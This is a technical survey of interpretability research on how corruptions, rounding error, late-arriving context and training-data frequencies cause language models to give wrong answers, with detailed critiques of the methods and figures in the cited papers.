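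The researchers attempted a permanent repair by training small additions to a few neighbouring layers at a time, so that the model would cope better with corrupted problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, additions at layers 8–11 lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 7.8 percentage points, while additions in the last four layers raised it by 0.3. On clean problems, an addition altered every layer above it, and the lowest additions caused the largest total disturbance. The harm nearly disappeared on multiple-choice questions, which need only a single-token answer. This suggests that much of the harm builds up as the model writes out a solution.

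### A large divergence can be harmless

Llama-3 diverges more than Phi-3.5 but loses fewer answers. With three further kinds of typing error, the final divergence was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3 (angles of 21 to 26 degrees) and 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5 (10 to 12 degrees). But Llama-3 kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean problems, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60–72%. Divergence therefore predicts the number of errors poorly, at least when comparing models. It is averaged over all tokens, so a name counts as much as a number needed for the sum. Cosines are also hard to compare between models, because if all of a model's states share a large common component, the angles between them are small whatever the text.

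Measures of damage can also disagree within one model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted encyclopedia text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The text that GPT-2 generated changed more when they replaced 30% of the characters at random (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they replaced 30% of the tokens at random (0.58). But the loss, the average negative log probability of the text, rose more with random tokens (from 3.9 to 8.6) than with random characters (from 3.9 to 7.2). They also compared random replacement tokens with ones chosen to raise the loss, using the same positions to keep the amount of editing constant. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models they tried.

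*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated size from direction more carefully, and in larger, newer models. The researchers reworded multiple-choice questions in six ways. In Qwen3-32B, 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8%) turned a right answer into a wrong one. Three quantities predicted which rewrites did this: the right option's logit lead on the original question, the size of the displacement when it entered layers 52–54, and how much it grew there. Together they reached an AUC of 95.3%, compared with 86.9% for the lead alone. The researchers chose those layers using the same questions, so the 95.3% is probably slightly too high.

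Growth in a displacement can come from stretching it or from turning it. If δ is the displacement entering the layers, Hu and colleagues write the one leaving them as

δ′ = (1 + q)δ + r

where r is at right angles to δ. The squared growth factor is then (1 + q)² + ρ², with ρ the length of r relative to δ. Failed rewrites showed more squared growth than successful rewrites of the same question, and the difference in ρ² was 87% as large as the whole difference. On the way to a wrong answer, the displacement mostly acquired new directions instead of getting longer along the old one.

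Hu and colleagues then intervened on 72 failures. Moving the layer 54 state at the last token halfway back to its clean counterpart restored the right answer in 51% of them, while random shifts of equal size did so in 3%. Part of this effect is expected, because a state so close to the output already contains much of the answer. In a later test, they therefore used directions from other questions with the same answer letter. These corrected 7% of failures, while the question's own direction corrected 43%. No single direction stands for "error". When the researchers rotated the order of the answer options, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused a failure in only one of the four orders, and none did so in all four.

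### Plateaus and the directions that break them

Later layers hardly respond when a state turns by a small angle, but past a certain point their response rises steeply. Researchers call the range with little response an activation plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that such regions are absent from untrained networks, appear during training and get sharper boundaries as models grow. Moving gradually from one prompt's state to another's usually crosses just one boundary.

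A network might need plateaus because its features interfere with one another, so absent concepts produce faint signals. If every layer computed with these signals as if they were real, they would accumulate. A network with overlapping features therefore has to suppress weak, scattered activity while letting through features that are really present. This corrects errors only in the sense of removing noise, and the content that remains may still be false.

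In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B for this kind of correction. For 30 short texts, they rotated the layer 2 state at the last token towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the state near the top of the network moved. The breaking angle is the rotation at which that movement passes a set threshold. To get directions for likely features, which they call contrastive directions, they wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged the differences between their states.

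The test compares two such directions with mixtures of them. If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles along the two directions, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture, the mixture's breaking angle α should satisfy

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

The researchers wanted to know the exponent p. At p = 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters, so a mixture of directions breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction. When p is above 2, a mixture must be larger than a pure direction to break the plateau. In the limit as p goes to infinity, each direction has its own threshold, and pushes along different directions no longer add up.

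For an even mixture (φ = 45°) of two features with equal breaking angles, the equation reduces to

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For the pair wealth and gender, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p = 2.4, which gives a factor of 2^0.083, or about 1.06. A perturbation that mixes the two features must therefore be about 6% larger than one along a single feature to break the plateau. If each feature alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture breaks it at 32. The increase can't exceed 41%, however large p is.

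The median exponent p was 2.30 across 318 pairs of contrastive directions, compared with 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder and 2.02 for random ones. The median was also 2.02 in the strictest control, which averaged the differences between unrelated texts to produce directions with the statistics of real states but no shared concept. The contrastive result held in five other models, and p fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. In a toy network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions matched the features only roughly, with a cosine of 0.8. The real exponent in language models could therefore be higher than 2.3.

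The 6% effect could be larger for random noise, which spreads over far more than two directions. If the same formula held for n equally weighted features at right angles, an evenly spread disturbance would need n^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push of one along a single feature. With 100 features and p = 2.4, that is 1.47 times. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment covered only pairs of features.

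This suggests that an error resembling a concept should survive where random noise of the same size fades. The swap of Texas for California by Lindsey and colleagues is consistent with this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test it, since they measured how far states moved and not whether answers became false. They also point out that plateaus could come from some general robustness unrelated to features. In early attempts to find features by searching for high values of p, they found directions that did not behave like features.

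### Evidence that disturbances fade

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar geometry as a set of basins, regions into which the layers pull nearby states. The researchers made artificial states with the same average and correlations as real ones and inserted them into three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At many layers the artificial states shrank, whereas real states generally grow a little. In later layers, the artificial states' growth approached that of real ones. The researchers interpret this as the model moving the artificial states into more natural regions. Between pairs of real states, they found barriers where the layers push neighbouring points apart.

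In this picture, the layers pull a state toward the centre of whichever basin it is in. A small displacement therefore fades if the state stays in the right basin, but a state that crosses a boundary ends up near the centre of the wrong one. Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. They asked Llama 3 why the sky is blue and moved the state at only the first token of its response into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states at later tokens also tended to fall in the refusal basin. So the same mechanism that removes noise can also make a misplaced state more typical of the wrong response. Some of the basin measurements used no preceding text except a start marker, so they reflect the MLPs more than attention.

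A result from Llama-3.1-8B is evidence against the idea that concept-like errors survive. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" and "betrayal" to the residual stream. Over the following layers, the disturbance along the added direction decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1. This decay also seems to contradict Labiosa and colleagues, who saw almost no recovery from typing errors in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

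The two experiments disturb the model differently. An added vector enters at one layer and leaves the input words and the layers below correct, so attention can still draw on undamaged information. A typing error is in the input, so every layer builds on it. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that a disturbance that fades along its original direction may persist in other directions. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, so some trace of the disturbance must have reached the output.

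Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added tiny random shifts to the token embeddings of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the initial shift (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 would be exact proportion), down to a floor set by rounding. This is compatible with a plateau that slopes gently, but it means that small disturbances don't simply vanish.

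Jaca and colleagues attribute the growth to attention and the MLPs, which can stretch a difference between states. Normalisation counteracts this growth before each part of a layer by removing the component of the disturbance that points along the state and dividing the rest by the state's overall size. The residual stream still carries the full disturbance forward. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that residual connections may also damp disturbances, by letting training build many parallel paths so that a fault in one matters less. Neither explanation requires the network to recognise features, so damping by itself is not evidence of feature-specific correction.

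### Rounding as a disturbance

Rounding introduces small disturbances into every model, even when nobody adds any. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, numbers just above 256 are two apart, so (256 + 1) + 1 rounds back to 256 at each step, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many requests they handle together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the order of addition changes the output even when the software always picks the most likely token, and that using 32-bit numbers almost eliminates the variation.

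*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts that models produced from the same prompts in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit formats. The texts differed for 49–100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. In the small model TinyLlama, rounding error built up through all 22 layers for every prompt, and it was no larger where the chosen token changed. However, the gap between the two highest logits was much smaller there, with a median of about 0.00001, against 5.9 in comparable cases where the texts stayed the same. The researchers then recomputed the final conversion to logits in 32-bit numbers whenever the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points.

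Quantisation, which stores numbers in even fewer bits to save memory and time, can produce errors too large for this remedy. When Du and colleagues used an 8-bit format in all the layers, most of the error came from the layers, and the remedy gained one point.

A model's output can change without getting worse. On programming tasks, the two 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code only 26% of the time, but their programs passed or failed the same tests in 98% of cases. The differences mattered more on GSM8K, where one version was right and the other wrong on 19% of the problems.

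## "Bank" beside a river: a word misread before its context arrives

A model can misread a prompt that is free of errors and contains everything the answer requires. In an example from *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024), John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and the model is asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there. A model that answers "yes" has taken the bank for a financial institution, even though "fishing" appears earlier in the sentence. According to the paper's race conditions hypothesis, the information about fishing does reach "bank", but in too high a layer for the model to use it when processing the question.

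### Two transfers in the right order

In computing, a race condition is a fault that occurs when a result depends on which of several parallel processes finishes first. A transformer processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, layer by layer, and answering the fishing question takes two transfers of information. First, attention has to carry the cue from "fishing" to "bank", so that the state at "bank" represents a riverside. Attention at the question's tokens then has to copy that meaning from "bank" towards the position where the model produces its answer.

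Suppose that "bank" acquires the river sense in layer a, and that layer b is the last one in which the question's tokens take information from "bank". Attention in layer b works on the states that layer b − 1 produced, so the question receives the right sense only if

a ≤ b − 1

Suppose b is 20. If "bank" acquires the river sense in layer 12, attention in layers 13 to 20 can pass it on to the question's tokens. If "bank" acquires that sense only in layer 24, no later layer can pass it on. The state at "bank" is then correct from layer 24 to the top of the network, but attention has already copied the financial sense to the question's tokens, so the remaining layers compute a sensible answer about a financial bank.

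Even when the cue comes before "bank" in the text, its information can reach the state at "bank" too late, after earlier layers have misread the word. If "bank" came first, as in "He went to the bank with his fishing rod", the causal mask would keep the cue out of that state altogether, and the model would have to combine the two words at a later token.

Nothing in the architecture sets b at 20. Attention at the question mark could take the sense from "bank" in layer 30, or take it directly from "fishing". The hypothesis therefore needs evidence that trained models copy this information only within a limited range of layers, and that the route through "bank" matters more than the alternatives. The second point is not obvious, since Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they examined.

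### The window in Gemma

Lepori and colleagues looked for this range in Gemma-2-9b-it, the 42-layer instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B. They wrote three datasets of questions that a model can answer only by using the context. The questions come in pairs, and a pair counts as correct only if the model answers both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 71% of single questions right would get only 50% of the pairs right.

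The researchers also added as many as five distractor sentences, which are irrelevant to the answer but make errors more common. The race conditions hypothesis can explain this, because the attention weights at each position sum to one, so extra sentences can draw weight away from the cue or the ambiguous word and delay the transfer.

Another possible cause is that models raise the logit of any token that has appeared in the context, as *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports. If a prompt asks where Greece is located, a preceding statement that Japan is in Asia raises the logit of "Asia". Putting a random word such as "Promotion" in the context raises its logit too. This effect probably explains little of the harm in yes-or-no questions, because a distractor would have to contain "yes" or "no" to favour one answer directly.

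To find out when the model uses the context, Lepori and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, but only in certain layers. If the answer stays the same, it does not depend on that connection in those layers. The window in which the connections mattered closed at around layer 20, slightly before the middle of the network. They found a similar pattern in Llama-2-13B and in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the window ended near layer 10 of 26, or 38% of the depth.

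These ablations show that the timing matters, but blocking a connection removes everything it carries, including information about grammar and topic that is unrelated to the word's sense.

### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

The second half of the paper tests the hypothesis with cross-patching and backpatching. Cross-patching is ordinary activation patching between two prompts. Backpatching, which needs only one prompt, copies a state from a higher layer to the same position in a lower layer and lets the model recompute everything above. If "bank" acquired the river sense only in layer 24, backpatching could insert that state at layer 10, early enough for the model to use it when processing the question.

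This makes backpatching a more specific test than the ablations. If the model had never computed the right sense, there would be no correct state to move. When backpatching repairs the error, it suggests that the model computed the right sense but used it too late.

Lepori and colleagues compared the results with a noise baseline. Any such repair needs this comparison because changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always makes it right, so even random noise will correct some errors.

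The repairs support the hypothesis, but Lepori and colleagues consider them impractical. Backpatching requires one run to produce the late state and another to use it, and someone has to choose the word and both layers. Changing the model permanently is no easier. *A Lens into Interpretable Transformer Mistakes via Semantic Dependency* also traced wrong answers to particular tokens whose states encoded the wrong relation to other words. It found that the same parameters encode correct relations in other contexts, so adjusting them to fix one sentence can cause errors in another.

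A simpler remedy might be to have the model write which kind of bank is meant before it answers. The word "river" would then be a new token, and its states would represent water from the first layer upward. The architecture makes this plausible, but the patching experiments do not test it.

### Two senses that look alike near the output

If a middle layer can settle the reading of "bank", it matters how well the states at different depths separate the two senses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as a mouse that a cat chases and a wireless mouse. It tests GPT-2 (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). In all three models, the angle between the states for the two senses was largest in the middle layers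 and shrank again towards the output, but the next-token predictions differed most in the final layers.

These results are compatible because the angle between two states depends on what they share as well as how they differ. For example, the invented states (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.2. If later layers raise the shared first number to 10, the distance falls to 0.02, although the second numbers differ by as much as before. The unembedding matrix can still turn that difference into very different logits. A researcher who saw only the falling distance might wrongly conclude that the model no longer distinguished the two senses.

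Scott and colleagues also patched states between contexts and concluded that the late states still determine the output. This result is almost inevitable at the top of the network, where copying a state also copies the prediction.

No position can attend to later ones, which complicates some of their examples. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical through "bank", so every layer's state at "bank" is identical too. Swapping those states can't change anything, and a patch can have an effect only at a later position.

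The study also excludes failures by design. For the patching experiment, the researchers kept only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed clearly, which left 66–86 pairs of unrelated senses per model from 190 candidates. The results therefore describe how models represent senses they do distinguish. They fit the window in Gemma, since the senses are easiest to tell apart at about the depth where they are needed for the question. However, they cannot show that late separation causes errors.

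### A map of concepts at each layer

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (DST), Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) tried to follow a misreading through all the layers. Their method combines existing tools. It first traces causal paths through the model to find the concepts that matter to the output. It then uses patching to measure how far the states drift at the important layers, and links that drift to particular words in the prompt. Finally, it combines the results into a network for each layer, where the nodes are concepts and the weights show how strongly they are linked.

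One of their prompts mentions a trunk in a forest and asks whether it is an automobile part. In the network for a wrong answer, the link from "trunk" to "car" is stronger than the link that the forest supports, from "trunk" to "tree". Bhatia and colleagues summarise this competition in a score, distributional semantics strength:

DSS = (total strength of the correct links) / (total strength of all active links)

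If the link to "tree" had a strength of 0.6 and the link to "car" a strength of 0.2, the DSS would be 0.75. Swapping the two strengths would make it 0.25.

They follow the DSS from layer to layer and mark three points. The onset is where a wrong association consistently appears and the score starts to fall. At the inversion, the wrong links become stronger than the right ones, so the score drops below 0.5. At the commitment layer, the correct links have collapsed and the strength of the wrong ones has settled. In a trace of the "bank" error in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the concept "money" begins to compete with "river" at layer 15, and layer 28 is the commitment layer.

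The first version of the paper calls commitment irreversible and a "point of no return", but in this trace it comes at the end of Qwen3-0.6B's 28 layers, when no later layer remains to reverse the error. The markers also describe what the model did without intervention, so they don't show whether an intervention could still have changed the answer. In the much larger Qwen3-32B, the late repairs that Hu and colleagues tried worked about half the time.

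In the 2026 revision, Bhatia and colleagues more carefully describe errors as a drift through the layers and say that DST is "not a mechanistic decomposition" of the whole forward pass. This describes the method better, since a network of a few concepts leaves out most of what a state contains. They also acknowledge in their limitations section that they have not causally isolated the two pathways they describe, one based on associations and the other on context. They use the same pathways to explain other errors, such as a model naming Elon Musk when the prompt is about the lesser-known Elon Ganor.

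The paper's main quantitative evidence is a correlation of −0.863 between DSS and hallucination. In the first version, the correlation is between each model's average score and its hallucination rate. The revision reports the same −0.863 for a renamed score, CAS, calculated for each example. Correlations between averages are usually stronger than correlations between individual cases, because averaging removes noise. The two analyses are unlikely to agree to three decimals, so at least one version probably describes the figure wrongly.

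Even if the figure is correct, it is less surprising than it looks. The researchers need to know which links are correct to calculate the score, and they take it from the last layer, immediately before the output. If the wrong concept dominates there, a wrong answer is nearly certain. A score from layer 15 that predicted the error would be much stronger evidence for a gradual process.

Bhatia and colleagues also rated how faithfully different methods explain a model's answers. On questions from *Racing Thoughts*, DST averaged 0.71 across four small models, against 0.59 for the best single alternative. Part of the rating checks whether an explanation's logic leads to the correct conclusion, which is odd when the model's answer was wrong. To validate the rating, they had five language models score 100 explanations, and these scores correlated with it at 0.92. However, the language models were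 given only the prompt, the answer and the explanation, so they could assess whether an explanation was plausible but not whether it matched the computation.

In one example, a prompt stated that the capital of Chad had just been renamed Canberra and asked whether Canberra was now its name, and the model answered "no". DST's explanation was that the model had relied on real geography, which seems a likely cause. The judges gave this explanation 2.15 out of 10 because real geography contradicted the prompt.

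### Different depths for different measures

If models committed to every misreading at the same layer, monitoring software could watch that layer. Evidence from audio models at first seems to favour a very early one. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-Omni, which processes both sound and text in 48 layers. They collected 73 clips about which the model answered correctly from the recording but wrongly from its own written caption alone. For example, it answered "lion" from the recording of a roar but "wolf" from the caption.

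The researchers used the logit lens to find the layer where the wrong concept first took over. The median was 12% of the way through the model, or about layer 6. In 46 of the 73 cases, the wrong concept took over in the first 35% of the layers, but in 11 it did so only at the output layer.

As is usual with the logit lens, the early-layer readings are the least reliable, and Fan and colleagues restrict their main claims to the middle of the network. In a separate test where guessing would be right 25% of the time, early-layer readings gave the correct option 41% of the time with the real recording and 38% with silence, so the sound contributed little to them.

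These errors also differ from the misreading of "bank" because the caption left out the decisive detail, so the model never received the cue. An early wrong guess is unsurprising in that case, and we can learn little from it about a prompt in which the cue arrives late.

Fan and colleagues' patching experiment is a closer parallel to the window in Gemma. They took ten clips that the model got right with the sound and wrong without it. In the runs without sound, they restored the states from the successful runs, but only at the audio positions. Restoring them in the first 35% of the layers repaired all ten answers, and restoring them in the middle layers repaired nine. Restoring them in the last fifth repaired none, presumably because the audio information had already reached the other positions. Removing the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, while removing any single interior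 layer lowered it by at most 10. The interior layers can evidently compensate for one another, which makes a single decisive layer less likely.

Other measures point to later layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that the probability of the model's answer is near chance in early layers, rises through the middle layers, and often jumps near the end. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, removing the direction that represents the answer changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, with the largest effect in late layers. The paper explicitly does not claim this as a universal rule.

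*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) tested commitment by skipping layers while Gemma 2 2B wrote rhyming couplets. Without layers 22 to 25, none of ten couplets rhymed. But those are the network's last four layers, and skipping them could disrupt the output for reasons unrelated to choosing a rhyme.

The task also matters. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) ran small models on finished answers and their source documents. They measured each layer's attention to the source and looked for the layer where this measure best separated supported answers from unsupported ones. The table gives that layer's depth as a percentage of the network.

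| Reader model | Question answering | Checking a claim | Summaries | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71% | 83% | 67% | 71% |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 79% | 57% | 64% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 50% | 32% | 21% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 81% | 56% | 16% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 43% | 45% | 40% |

For question answering, the most informative layer is always in or very close to the upper third of the network. For summaries, it is shallower in every model, though only slightly in the smallest. Singh and colleagues suggest that question answering creates a conflict between the source and memorised facts, which the deep layers resolve. They also write that the most informative layer for checking a claim always comes earlier than the one for question answering, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B it comes later.

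These depths show where an error can be detected from a reader model's attention. They cannot show when the original model went wrong, because the reader models did not write the answers. They still count against monitoring one fixed layer, since the best layer for summaries is at 64% of the depth in one LLaMA-3 model and at 16% in another.

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measure different events. In a single run of the "bank" example, the question's tokens may copy the wrong sense before layer 20, while "yes" becomes the most likely output only near the top. A logit lens at the final position would detect only the second event. Lepori and colleagues located their window by changing the computation, so it is the better guide to when a correction at "bank" can still help.

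### Skipping the suspected layers

Some proposed remedies assume that software can find the harmful layers while the model is running. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, removed layers from LLaMA3-8B and found that its accuracy on TruthfulQA improved without certain deep ones. They concluded that hallucinations tend to arise in deep layers. Their method, DeLask, therefore works only in the upper half of the network. It uses the logit lens to get a next-token distribution p_j after each layer j, and then compares the latest change in that distribution with the previous one:

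c_j = cos(p_j − p_(j−1), p_(j−1) − p_(j−2))

A negative value means that the layer has reversed the direction of the previous change. If c_j falls below a threshold, DeLask blends the layer's state with the one before it:

h_j ← α h_j + (1 − α) h_(j−1), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−β c_j))

h_j is h_(j−1) plus what layer j added, so the blend keeps a fraction α of that addition. Li and colleagues intend α to approach zero for the most suspicious layers. But with their best setting, β = 0.01, α only falls from 0.4996 at the threshold of −0.15 to 0.4975 at the most extreme value, −1. DeLask therefore removes about half the contribution of every layer it flags.

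The gains are small. On TruthfulQA's single-answer test, LLaMA3-8B improved from 39.72% to 41.74%, which is about 16 of the 817 questions. On the other benchmarks it gained between 0.2 and 1.7 percentage points. The researchers tried five thresholds on TruthfulQA itself, and −0.15 worked best. The other four raised the score by only 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the reported gain of about 2 points is probably somewhat too high.

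Starting DeLask at layer 4 instead of layer 16 cut accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 55.42% to 37.24%. This drop doesn't show that errors begin in deep layers. All later layers depend on the early ones, so weakening the early layers damages right answers whether or not those layers also cause wrong ones.

A reversal is also ambiguous, because a layer that corrects a bad early guess changes the direction of the prediction just as much as one that spoils a good guess. DeLask halves both. In the fisherman example, it would probably act too late anyway. If the question's tokens have already copied the financial sense of "bank" by the middle of the network, weakening a later layer does not give them the river sense.

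## A famous name in place of a rare one: how training-data frequencies enter

The financial sense of "bank" is also the more common one, which probably gives it an advantage when the context comes late. This advantage can be greater with names. Bhatia and colleagues prompted a model with a description of Elon Ganor, a little-known photo artist and technology entrepreneur. The model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor".

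Bhatia and colleagues' concept map for this prompt, made with Distributional Semantics Tracing, covers only the final layer, where general descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur" lead to "Musk". The map therefore shows which association was strongest at the end, but not at which layer it became strongest. They argue that the model did use the prompt, but that the training text pairs such descriptions with Musk so often that the description itself moved the residual stream towards the wrong man. They didn't test this by counting the pairings in the training text, but other researchers have made similar counts.

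### Sets of words that trigger a name

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) traces false outputs to small sets of words in the prompt. In one example, the prompt described a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the open model Olmo-7B named singers born elsewhere. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely. The added sentence is no evidence for Elton John, but he wrote songs for the film, so his name and its title often occur together.

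They measure the association between an output o and a set of prompt words s as

Ψ(o, s) = log( P(o | s) / P(o) )

P(o) is how often the output o appears across all prompts. P(o | s) is how often it appears when the prompt contains the words in s, in that order but not necessarily side by side. If a name appears in 1% of outputs overall and in 5% of outputs when the prompt contains s, Ψ is log 5, or about 1.6.

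If the associations act independently, they add up:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ_s Ψ(o, s)

Adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that both singers start at 1%. "Singer" together with "El" multiplies Elton John's probability by 20 and Elvis Crespo's by 4, and "born in New York" triples Crespo's and leaves John's unchanged. John ends at 20% and Crespo at 12%, so the birthplace raises Crespo's probability, but not enough to overtake John's. Independence can't hold exactly, because the sets overlap ("singer" is part of "singer … El"), and Sun and colleagues offer the sum as an intuition, not a proof.

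Frequency enters when the model learns these associations. For a simplified form of attention, Sun and colleagues show that the training signal for an association has a ceiling proportional to

P(s) × |P_model(o | s) − P_data(o | s)|

The first factor is how often the trigger occurs in the training data, and the second is how wrong the model still is about what follows it. If one trigger occurs in one training example in a thousand, another occurs in one in ten million, and the model is equally wrong about both, the ceiling is 10,000 times as high for the common trigger. The model can therefore remain badly wrong about the rare one with little pressure to change.

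They also prove that a transformer could store such sets of words as nearly separate directions in its states, with the final weights linking each direction to the outputs that tend to follow. In their construction, layer ℓ can represent sets of fewer than 2^ℓ tokens, so five layers would be enough for a set of 31. The proof doesn't show whether trained models actually store associations this way.

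The tracing test is more direct. To find the trigger for a false output, the researchers made 512 variants of a prompt by randomly replacing tokens with similar ones, and searched for the words whose presence best predicted the false output. They kept only those words, filled the rest of the prompt in four ways, including at random, and checked whether the same false output returned. When they kept half of the prompt's tokens, it returned 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the words picked by the best older method. In Olmo-7B the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

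This comparison favours the new method because it searches for reproducible triggers, while the older methods rank words by their importance in a single prompt. Some of the seven test domains also have few possible answers, so the same output can recur by chance. Biographies are closer to the Ganor case, and for them the Llama figures were 29% with the new method and at most 4.9% with the older ones.

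Even meaningless text can be a trigger. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise a scientific paper, giving it only the paper's web address. The model instead described the much more famous paper that introduced the Adam optimiser, a standard training method. Fragments of the address produced that paper's title even when the researchers surrounded them with a sentence about a cat or random words in several scripts.

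Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could count how often documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. Across their test domains, this share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the output in the model. The correlation is good evidence that co-occurrence matters, although only retraining the model without those documents could show that co-occurrence causes the errors.

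### Paths that a model reuses or shortens

Retraining is practical with small models and artificial data. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on paths through random networks in which they knew every real link. Each node stands for an entity, such as a person, and each link for a relation between two entities.

The first experiment used a network of ten nodes. Each prompt listed some of its links and asked for a path that used only those. Early in training, the models often answered with links that existed in the full network but weren't in the prompt. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse. Models trained on 20% of the nearly four million examples later learned to follow the prompt, but those trained on 0.1% (about 4,000) never did, even though the loss kept falling.

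The Ganor error looks similar, because the familiar link from "technology entrepreneur" to "Musk" overrides the description in the prompt. But a large model has had far more training in following prompts than these small ones, so the experiment shows only that path reuse can occur, not that it caused this error.

The prompts in the second experiment contained no links, so the models had to rely on what they had memorised from networks of 1,000 nodes. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% and then fell as training continued. In networks with ten tightly knit communities it fell from 100% to 98%, but with fifty communities it fell from 97% to 85%. The models had begun to skip nodes, which Dai and colleagues call path compression. Most often they jumped to a node three links away.

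They attribute it to co-occurrence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of a model's prediction after node A reflects the nodes one step after A and 30% reflects the nodes two steps after it. If A has ten equally common successors, each gets 7%. If half of all paths from A reach node C at the second step, C gets 15%. The most likely continuation is then a direct link from A to C, which doesn't exist. The model has correctly learned that A and C occur together, but not that another node must come between them.

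Dai and colleagues also write that the models jump to well-connected nodes, which would correspond to famous names, but the evidence for this is thin. In their example, the wrongly predicted nodes rose from 0.06 standard deviations below the average number of outgoing links to 0.025 above it, so they were still about average.

Adding layers did not prevent path compression. It also appeared when the researchers turned the paths into short stories about people and trained models of 6 to 24 layers on them. When trained on the stories, the models left out the fewest intermediate people early in training. The main doubt is whether these results apply to large models, which are usually trained on most documents only a few times. In the 1,000-node experiment, the models went through all the training data seven times between measurements. However, famous facts recur in many documents, so compression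 may affect them more than rare ones.

### Early guesses and late choices

The bias towards frequent tokens that the tuned lens finds in early layers is different from the bias towards Musk. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of", made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, but only about a third of its final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early guesses. To check that the lens wasn't the cause, the researchers retrained it with updates for the most frequent token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early layers.

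The model chooses names and other facts much later. When a correct answer was three tokens long, its first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 of 32 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The paper reports this only for correct answers. If wrong names behave the same way, their later tokens need little computation once the first is in place, which would help explain why a wrong name still comes out complete and correctly spelt.

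Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to locate the failure itself. They started from a two-step picture of how models recall facts, in which either step can fail. MLPs in the lower layers first retrieve many attributes of the subject, and attention in the upper layers then selects the one the question asks for.

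The researchers tested Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J on about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank facts. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they classed the error as a failure of selection. Otherwise, they classed it as a failure of retrieval. Selection failures made up 78% of errors in Llama-2 and 70% in Pythia, but only 33% in GPT-J. The 1% cut-off is arbitrary, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so these shares are rough.

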